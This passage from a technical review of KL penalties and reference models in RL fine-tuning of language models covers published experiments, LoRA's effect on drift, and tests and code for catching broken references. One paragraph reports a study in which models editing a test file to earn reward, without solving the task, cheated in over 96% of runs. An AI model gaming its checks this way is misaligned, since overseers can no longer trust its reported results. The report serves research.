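Two papers varied β. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *AGPO* (2026) measured accuracy on the MATH benchmark of 77.2% with β = 0, 76.8% with 0.0005 and 76.3% with 0.001. *iGRPO* (2026) found only small differences for values up to 0.001, with the best overall score at 0.0001, and chose 0 for simplicity. But these penalties are at most a fortieth of the 0.04 in the Open-R1-Video trainer, so the sweeps are weak evidence about the effect of losing a penalty of ordinary strength. *AGPO* also attributes its result to its own algorithm, which learns mainly by making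 wrong answers less likely, and notes that GRPO and PPO depend on the KL constraint. Even with that algorithm, performance at β = 0 declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, reports a case where removing the penalty was disastrous. Kaddour trained small transformers from scratch to output a sequence of binary tokens in reverse order, with a reward only if the whole sequence was right. These are the shares of sequences with any mistake after training:

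| Sequence length | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | Above 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | Above 95% |

Without the KL penalty, the error rose during training instead of falling. Kaddour concludes that this penalty is GRPO's main stabiliser when rewards are sparse.

However, the models in these runs had no SFT checkpoint to use as a fixed reference, so Kaddour penalised distance from the policy that had generated the current batch, with β = 0.04. Each batch was used for several passes. As noted earlier, a shared reference has the same effect in some trainers that make several updates per batch, so a run with the bug in those trainers would belong in the column *with* the penalty. The table is therefore good evidence that a short-term reference matters when a trainer reuses batches under sparse reward, but it doesn't show what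 happens when a fixed reference is lost.

A test in a related set-up helps explain the effect. Kaddour removed from the loss the groups whose responses all earned the same reward, where only the KL term acts, and GRPO's error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. These groups provide no reward signal about the task, but they were apparently keeping the policy in place while the others moved it.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) needed the KL penalty for only one of three tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write stories with β = 0.001, because Llama models did not train stably without the penalty. They used no penalty when training Qwen2.5 models to repair faulty programs and solve arithmetic puzzles. Because they used each batch for a single update, a reference that shared the policy's weights would have had the same effect as setting β = 0. Given the instability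 they reported, this could have destabilized the story runs.

The difference could come from the model family or from the task, since only the story runs used Llama. The rewards also differed. Unit tests scored the programs and puzzles, while another language model scored the stories, and that kind of reward is easier to exploit with a narrow set of tricks. Training without a penalty was not always unstable, however. In a later comparison on the same story task, a run with β = 0 finished with a higher reward than the runs with a penalty, but its stories were less like human ones.

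In the same paper, Damani and colleagues warn against blaming the reference for every bad outcome. In the arithmetic task, the model could earn the reward by editing the test file instead of solving the puzzle. With β at 0, 0.001 and 0.01, ordinary reinforcement learning after SFT cheated in more than 96% of cases. They suggest that a cheating answer can reuse most of the SFT model's tokens and so incur little KL penalty. A correct reference would not have prevented the cheating, at least at those values of β.

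Weakening the penalty can do harm well before it reaches zero. *Where to Look* (2026) applied GRPO to an SFT model that explores a scene to reach a target viewpoint. The SFT model succeeded in 24.8% of cases, compared with 15.0% after GRPO with β = 0.05 and 9.4% with β = 0.01. A reference that left out four-fifths of the divergence would weaken the penalty as much as lowering β from 0.05 to 0.01. But performance fell even with the stronger penalty, so the main problem probably lay elsewhere in the training.

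These runs suggest that a shared reference does the least damage when a program can check the answers and each batch is used for only a few small updates. It is riskier when the reward comes from a model or when training is already close to unstable. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so this is an interpretation of scattered results.

### Whether LoRA hides a missing penalty

LoRA may limit drift by itself, since it trains few parameters and leaves the rest frozen. If so, a run could lose its KL penalty and still produce a good model.

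The idea dates back at least to Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*. They trained the original LLaMA 7B using PPO and a rank-8 adapter on the attention layers, then had a pool of language models compare the trained model's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The trained model won 48.2% of comparisons without a KL penalty and 47.5% with the KL penalty from the codebase they built on, which sets negative k1 values to zero.

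The policy trained without a penalty had still moved, and by step 180 its true KL was about six times that of the run with ordinary k1. Its answers were also longer, averaging 218 tokens for a short biography compared with 171. The win rate did not reveal the missing penalty, but measuring KL against the correct checkpoint would have. Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to repeat the test with full fine-tuning, so they could not show that LoRA was the reason.

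Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, supply that comparison, along with a theoretical argument. They derive a limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≤ μ · exp(μ)

μ = √(r·k) · (‖B₀‖ · ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ · ‖ΔB‖)

Here r is the adapter's rank, k is the number of inputs to the layer, A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's starting matrices, and ΔA and ΔB are their changes during training. The double bars stand for the most a matrix can stretch a vector. The proof bounds the KL by the largest change in any log-probability, that change by the change in the logits, and the change in the logits by how far A and B have moved. A lower rank gives a smaller μ and therefore a tighter limit.

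The proof covers a single layer with yes-or-no outputs, trained by plain gradient descent, and holds only while the changes are small. It also assumes that both A₀ and B₀ are random, whereas standard LoRA starts B at zero. Rottman and colleagues call the result a heuristic motivation, but even that may overstate the support for the factor √r. By definition, ΔA can't stretch a vector by more than ‖ΔA‖, whatever its rank, so the same steps work without the factor. Rank would then matter only through the sizes of the matrices. The result is also only an upper limit on the KL, so it doesn't show that the KL grows with rank.

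The experiments are more persuasive. Rottman and colleagues used GRPO to train Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on school math problems for 300 steps, at ranks from 4 to 128. The KL grew with rank in all three families, and was about ten times higher at ranks of 64 and above than at ranks up to 16. Removing a penalty of β = 0.05 changed average accuracy by −0.04 percentage points for Qwen, +1.49 for Gemma and +0.20 for Llama.

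For Gemma-3-1B, they also ran full fine-tuning:

| Training | Final reward with KL penalty | Final reward without |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 3.0 | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Just below 4.0 | Just below 4.0 |

This is the clearest evidence that LoRA can hide a missing penalty, but it comes from one small model and one random seed. The paper gives only one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is five times the rate in *DAPO*. Full fine-tuning may have collapsed partly because its steps were too large. If so, a lower rate would have helped as much as a penalty or an adapter did.

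If the result holds more widely, benchmark scores are least likely to suffer in adapter runs. Only in those runs can custom code fail to switch the adapter off, or name the same adapter twice, and either mistake leaves the policy with no fixed reference. These mistakes may therefore be hard to detect from the scores.

LoRA's low rank does not stop the KL penalty from undoing SFT when the adapter-off reference is the raw base model, because the policy can match that model exactly by shrinking its adapter to zero.

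### Moving and substituted references

Gorbatovski and colleagues' good results with a moving reference do not extend to every model and schedule. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) tried the same idea on image-generation models, copying the trained model into the reference every 32 steps. Once the reference had drifted far enough to lose some of its ability to generate images, it no longer restrained training, and the trained model began to degenerate too. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar risk when DPO runs in rounds and each round's policy becomes the next reference. If noisy preferences distort the model in one round, the next round is anchored to the distorted model, and the errors can build up.

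The closest published experiment to training with the wrong reference model is one that swapped the reference deliberately. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained models with DPO against references other than their starting points. Mistral-7b did better with mistral-v0.2 as its reference, and tulu-2-7b did better with llama3, even though the two use different tokenisers. A stronger reference did not always help, and the paper suggests that it has to be similar enough to the policy.

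So a reference that differs from the policy's starting point is not harmful in itself. But the experimenters chose these substitutes for their strength, while the usual accident replaces the SFT model with a weaker one, either a raw base model or a model that can't see the video. The experiment gives no reason to expect improvements from a weaker reference.

### Faults injected on purpose

None of these experiments broke the reference deliberately. No published run seems to have deliberately trained with a shared, trainable or wrongly loaded reference and then measured the finished model. Open-R1-Video comes closest, by accident, but its developers reported gains from the fix without giving numbers.

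Researchers have injected other faults into reinforcement learning for language models. *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) presents a framework that introduces disturbances of a chosen strength at a chosen time during training and records the reward, KL, entropy and response length. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) tests whether a cut-down model shows the same symptoms as the full one. In both models, a precision fault in the log-probabilities from generation raised the KL, and disabling policy updates held back the reward.

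The same approach would work for references. An experimenter could start several runs from one SFT checkpoint with the same data and reward, give each a different faulty reference, and measure every finished policy against the intended reference. Repeating the set with LoRA and with full fine-tuning would also show whether the Gemma result replicates.

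## Tests that tell the errors apart

Each construction error changes the log-probabilities differently, so a few measurements can usually identify it. The measurements all use one small batch, which the experimenter saves before the run and scores again later.

The batch needs text that a correct reference and a wrong one would score differently. In the "Paris" example, most of the log-ratio came from the end marker, so the batch should include complete exchanges in the chat template. If the model reads images, the batch also needs some examples with images. Responses of unequal length will reveal padding errors. The script should save one log-probability per token, because errors of opposite sign can cancel out in totals and averages.

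A separate script should then load the intended reference directly from its checkpoint, score the batch and save the result before training starts, so that it takes no memory from the run. It should build its inputs from the original messages and images, because a fault in the trainer's tensors would otherwise affect both sides of the comparison and go unnoticed. It should also use the trainer's precision to keep rounding differences small.

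### Before training

The first test compares the memory addresses of the policy's and the reference's tensors. A fully separate reference shares no addresses with the policy. The test detects one model under two names, a shallow copy, a model wrapped twice, and tensors shared through `assign=True`. In a Hydra model, the two should share some tensors, but only frozen ones. The test doesn't show whether the reference has the right weights or whether they will change later.

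The next test compares the optimiser's parameters with the reference's. Again, there should be no overlap. An overlap exposes a wrapper like `Pair`. Comparing addresses is better than comparing parameter objects, because of cases like `assign=True`. This test misses callbacks that write to the reference directly. Some distributed optimisers keep 32-bit copies of the weights at other addresses, so finding no overlap with those optimisers proves little.

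The next test is to score the saved batch twice under the reference, with the policy in training mode, as it would be during a real step. The two results should be identical, or differ only by rounding if the GPU adds numbers in a varying order. If dropout is active in the reference, the differences are larger and change from pass to pass. This test can't detect an error that affects both passes equally, such as the wrong temperature.

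The final test compares the reference's scores with those from the separate script, which should agree apart from rounding. It shows whether the reference starts from the right checkpoint. It catches a raw base model left when the SFT adapter was switched off, a ZeRO-3 reload that lost changes made in memory, and a restart that used a half-trained policy as the reference. Because the inputs were prepared independently, it also catches a missing video or a doubled start token. A shared reference passes, since its weights are still correct before the first update. A wrong checkpoint also passes if the experimenter named it in both scripts.

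### At step 0

If the policy starts from the intended reference, the log-ratio should initially be 0 for every token, apart from rounding, and the DPO loss should be 0.693. The largest absolute log-ratio for any token is the number to check. The loss is less sensitive because an error that affects both responses in a pair equally cancels out. The mean of k1 can also be close to zero when the reference's scores are off by one token.

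When the log-ratio is not 0, comparing the policy's and reference's scores with the separate script's shows which side is wrong. If only the reference's scores match the script's, the fault is in the policy's forward pass. For example, the code may apply a temperature only to the policy.

Passing the step-0 test doesn't show that the reference is separate from the policy. A shared reference passes perfectly, and its result can even look cleaner than that of a correct reference with a little rounding error. A reference that the optimiser will train also passes, because its weights have not changed yet.

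In a resumed run, the policy has already moved away from the reference, so the log-ratio should return to its value just before the interruption. If it is 0 instead, the restart has probably replaced the reference.

### Changing a policy weight

The perturbation test can find shared weights without a training run. The script changes one of the policy's trainable tensors and rescores the batch with both models. The policy's scores should change and the reference's should not. If the policy's scores stay the same, the test is inconclusive because the change was too small or the tensor doesn't affect this batch.

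Changing one trainable tensor is enough to detect a fully shared model, but it can miss a partly shared one. For example, if only the lower layers are shared, changing an upper layer does not affect the reference. A quick way to cover both cases is to add noise to every trainable tensor at once and, if the reference changes, repeat the test on half of them at a time until the cause is clear. The script should restore the weights from a saved copy, because subtracting the noise would leave rounding errors.

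This test can't detect a reference that has its own weights but is also in the optimiser, or one that a callback will update.

### After some updates

The last check repeats the scoring during training. The reference's scores on the saved batch should not have changed, and the log-ratios should no longer be 0. Suppose the policy's log-probability for one saved response has risen from −40 to −37. A correct reference still gives −40, so the log-ratio is 3. A reference that shares the policy's weights gives −37, so the log-ratio is 0. A reference that trains more slowly than the policy might give −39. The log-ratio is then 2, which looks normal, so the script can detect the error only by comparing the reference's score with the saved −40.

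This check works only after the policy's weights have changed. The learning rate may be close to zero during the first updates, and storing weights in BF16 can round small updates away, so the check is worth repeating after ten, a hundred and a thousand steps.

In this sketch, `score_policy` and `score_ref` call the trainer's own scoring code without gradients and return one log-probability per response token:

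```python
def addresses(params):
    return {(p.device, p.untyped_storage().data_ptr()) for p in params}

def gap(a, b):                        # largest difference for any token
    return (a - b).abs().max().item()

held = [p for group in optimiser.param_groups for p in group["params"]]
print(addresses(policy.parameters()) & addresses(ref.parameters()))  # empty
print(addresses(held) & addresses(ref.parameters()))                 # empty

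policy.train()                        # as in a training step
ref_0, policy_0 = score_ref(batch), score_policy(batch)
print(gap(ref_0, score_ref(batch)))                  # 0
print(gap(ref_0, torch.load("intended.pt")))         # 0 or rounding
print(gap(policy_0, ref_0))                          # 0 or rounding

weight = policy.get_parameter(name)   # a tensor that the optimiser trains
backup = weight.detach().clone()
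with torch.no_grad():
    weight.add_(0.1 * torch.randn_like(weight))
print(gap(policy_0, score_policy(batch)))            # clearly above 0
print(gap(ref_0, score_ref(batch)))                  # 0
with torch.no_grad():
    weight.copy_(backup)

# After some updates
print(gap(ref_0, score_ref(batch)))                  # 0
print(gap(score_policy(batch), score_ref(batch)))    # above 0
```

### Adapters, sharded weights and moving references

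Some constructions change what counts as a pass:

| Test | Adapter-off reference | Sharded weights | Reference that moves by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | Base weights overlap, and none of them may train | Compare the shards on each GPU | Unchanged |
| Optimiser's parameters | Only parts that switching off the adapter removes | List trainable parameters before sharding | Unchanged |
| Two passes | Adapter off, policy in training mode | All processes score together | No update between passes |
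| Separate script | Score the merged SFT model | Unchanged | Valid until the first reference update |
| Step 0 | 0 with a new standard adapter | Unchanged | 0, and 0 again after each full copy of the policy |
| Changed weight | Change B | Gather the tensor, change it, shard it again | Run between reference updates |
| Saved batch | Constant, even after merging | Unchanged | Constant between reference updates |

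With a new LoRA adapter, the script has to change B, because changing A has no effect while B is zero.

Under DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, a parameter looks empty between forward passes, so the address comparison in the sketch can produce false matches or miss real ones. The perturbation test is more dependable. It can be run with DeepSpeed's `GatheredParameters` and `modifier_rank=0`, which gathers a tensor, lets one process change it and sends the new values to the others. These tests are best run on the cluster itself, since a trainer may build its reference differently there.

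For a moving reference, the script can also check the update rule on one tensor. If a reference weight is 1.0, the matching policy weight is 1.1 and α is 0.6, the new reference weight should be 1.06.

When the reference log-probabilities are computed in advance, there is no reference network to perturb, but the separate script can still check the stored values and the token hashes saved with them.

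### The signatures

The table assumes that the policy was meant to start from the intended reference and that the reference was meant to stay fixed.

| Error | Step 0 | Later steps | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Log-ratio 0, DPO loss 0.693 | Reference scores constant, log-ratio no longer 0 | All pass |
| Reference shares all weights | Log-ratio 0, DPO loss 0.693 | Log-ratio and DPO loss unchanged, reference scores follow the policy | Changed weight |
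| Shared trunk, bias or embedding trains | Log-ratio 0 | Log-ratio usually too small, reference scores drift | Changed weight, for every trainable tensor |
| Optimiser trains the reference | Log-ratio 0 | DPO loss falls too fast, or KL stays too low; reference scores drift | Optimiser's parameters |
| Unplanned synchronisation | Log-ratio 0 | Reference scores jump at intervals | Saved batch |
| Restart adopts a later policy | Log-ratio 0 | Reference scores constant, distance from SFT model understated | Separate script |
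| Reference is the raw base model | Log-ratio not 0, largest on end markers | Reference scores constant | Separate script |
| Policy and reference are both the raw base model | Log-ratio 0 | Looks normal | Separate script |
| Dropout | Log-ratio noisy, k3 above 0 | Noise remains | Two passes, for each model |
| Precision differs | Small, repeatable log-ratio | Remains, and may grow | Separate script at both precisions |
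| Temperature on the policy only | Log-ratio not 0 | Policy's distribution flattens | Policy's scores against separate script |
| Reference reads other inputs | Log-ratio not 0, often on a few tokens | Remains | Separate script with its own inputs |
| Scores off by one token | Mean k1 near 0, k3 large | Remains | Token-by-token comparison |
| Merging changes the base weights | Log-ratio 0 | Reference scores creep, log-ratio doesn't show it | Saved batch |

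LoRA dropout doesn't appear at step 0, so the two-pass test on the policy is worth repeating after some updates.

### A sound reference with an unsound penalty

A reference can pass every test while the KL penalty still pushes the policy the wrong way or not at all. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, notes that practitioners watch the KL curve and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A normal curve is weaker evidence that the penalty is working. Lambert shows a run in which OLMo-2-7B trained with β = 0, so the penalty had no effect. The logged KL still rose and then wandered, which Lambert calls a healthy shape.

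Tang and Munos explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* how a penalty goes wrong when the code differentiates a KL estimate. The divergence is an average over the policy's samples, so updating the policy changes both the log-ratio of each sample and how often that sample occurs. Automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in the log-ratio. As a result, k1 in the loss has no effect on average, and k3 gives on average the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

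Tang and Munos regard k3's pull as an accident. The term exp(−d) − 1 only reduces the estimate's variance, and multiplying it by any constant leaves the estimate's average unchanged. Yet the gradient is proportional to that constant, so the penalty disappears when the constant is zero.

The reversed divergence is smallest at the same place, where the policy equals the reference, but it trades off against reward differently. The optimal policy becomes

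π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x,y))

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the prompt with two responses, where the reference gives B a probability of 0.1:

| β | Probability of B, intended penalty | Probability of B, k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | Above 0.999 | 0.91 |

The error can therefore make the penalty too weak or too strong, depending on β.

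For a single choice, k2 = d²/2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient, d·∇log π_θ, is correct. A token-by-token loss still ignores an early token's effect on later ones. The full gradient includes this effect by weighting each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end.

Tang and Munos first tested this on an artificial problem with 100 possible responses, where they could calculate the exact gradient. With no reward and a policy that started away from the reference, the divergence grew with k1 in the loss. With k3 in the loss it shrank, but more slowly than with a correct gradient. In language models, the effect depended on how far the policy was from the reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at a given KL as a correct token-level gradient. But when they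 trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, k3 in the loss made little progress, and gradients for the whole response worked best.

Shah and colleagues found larger differences in ordinary reinforcement learning, with the starting model as the reference throughout. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative average of 6.2% on two mathematics tests and 19.1% on three sets of college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. Their β was 50 times as large as Tang and Munos's, and the stronger penalty may explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and the reversed divergence, but neither explained the gap.

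The evidence that k1 in the loss causes instability is less consistent. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. The paper describes the Qwen run at β = 0.1 as stable in the text but unstable in a figure caption.

Even with a correct gradient, the penalty may not help. In these runs a larger β lowered accuracy, and in another test, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty did best. The penalty helped when training was asynchronous, meaning the responses came from an older version of the policy. In that setting, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

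Experimenters can check in the configuration file whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss. To put k1 in the reward, Shah and colleagues recommend setting `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` in verl. In OpenRLHF, users can do this by choosing the k1 estimator and leaving `use_kl_loss` unset.

### The importance-ratio fault in TRL

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes a fault of this kind in TRL's GRPO trainer, which pull request 6594 addressed. The fault involved the importance ratio, ρ, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Multiplying k3 by this ratio corrects the KL term for samples from an older policy. If gradients also flow through the ratio, the correction repairs k3's gradient:

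∇(ρ · k3) = ρ · (k3 + 1 − exp(−d)) · ∇log π_θ = ρ · d · ∇log π_θ

This works only if each token has its own ratio. According to Bajaj, when users set `importance_sampling_level="sequence"`, TRL used one averaged ratio for the whole response. Each token's gradient then includes the response's average k3 instead of the token's own. This happens even at the first update, when every ratio is 1, so checking the ratios would not reveal it.

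Bajaj's formula for the fault needs some caution because it is a secondary account of the pull request. The formula divides by the reference model's probability, but an importance ratio normally divides by the probability under the policy that generated the tokens. It also takes the arithmetic mean of the ratios. EasyDeL, a JAX training library, has a setting with the same name that averages the logarithms of the ratios and then takes the exponential. For ratios of 0.5 and 2, the arithmetic mean is 1.25 and EasyDeL's method gives 1.

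Bajaj writes that loss, reward and benchmark scores looked normal in affected runs, but shows no data from any of them. The fault affected TRL runs with the sequence setting only if β was above 0 and the KL correction was on, so the claim that it affected every run with that setting is too broad. Hugging Face's recipe for GSPO, which computes importance ratios for whole responses, sets β to 0, so the fault could not affect it.

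Bajaj also argues that no measurement during training could have exposed the fault without a comparison against the specification. A small test outside training can make that comparison. The script gives the loss function invented log-probabilities for a three-token response, with log-ratios of 0, 0 and 2 and no task reward, and reads the gradient for each token. Before multiplication by β and any division by length, the results should be:

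| Penalty | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| k2 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| k3 in the loss, ratio for each token | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| k3 in the loss, no ratio | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| k3 in the loss, one ratio for the response | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
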